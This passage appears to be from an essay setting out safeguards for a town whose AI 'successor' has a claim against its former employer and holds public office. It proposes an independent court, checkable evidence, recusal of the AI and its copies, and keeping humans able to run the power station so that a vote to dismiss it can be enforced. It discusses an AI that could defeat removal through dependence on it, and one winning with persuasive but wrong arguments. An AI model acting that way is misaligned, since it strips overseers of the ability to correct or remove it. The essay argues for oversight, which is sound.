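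The court that hears the claim should be independent of both sides. The successor could give evidence but would have no part in choosing the judges, and it would have to prove its case in a way that other people could check, as the residents of Flint did. If it said that the employer had hidden records, it should produce those records rather than assure the judges that it had worked out what they contained. The employer would need advisers about as able as the successor, or it might lose to a brilliant but wrong argument. The employer would also need a deadline for paying, since it has already had years to answer a letter.

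As a councillor, the successor should stand aside from any decision about the employer, and so should all its copies, which have the same interest in the result. It should not have to delete its anger before anyone will listen to it, just as an assault victim does not have to stop being angry before testifying.

The town also needs to be able to remove the successor from any office it holds. A council that depends on the successor to run its computers, count its votes and supply its electricity can vote to dismiss the successor but may be unable to enforce the decision, so somebody else should know how to run the power station.
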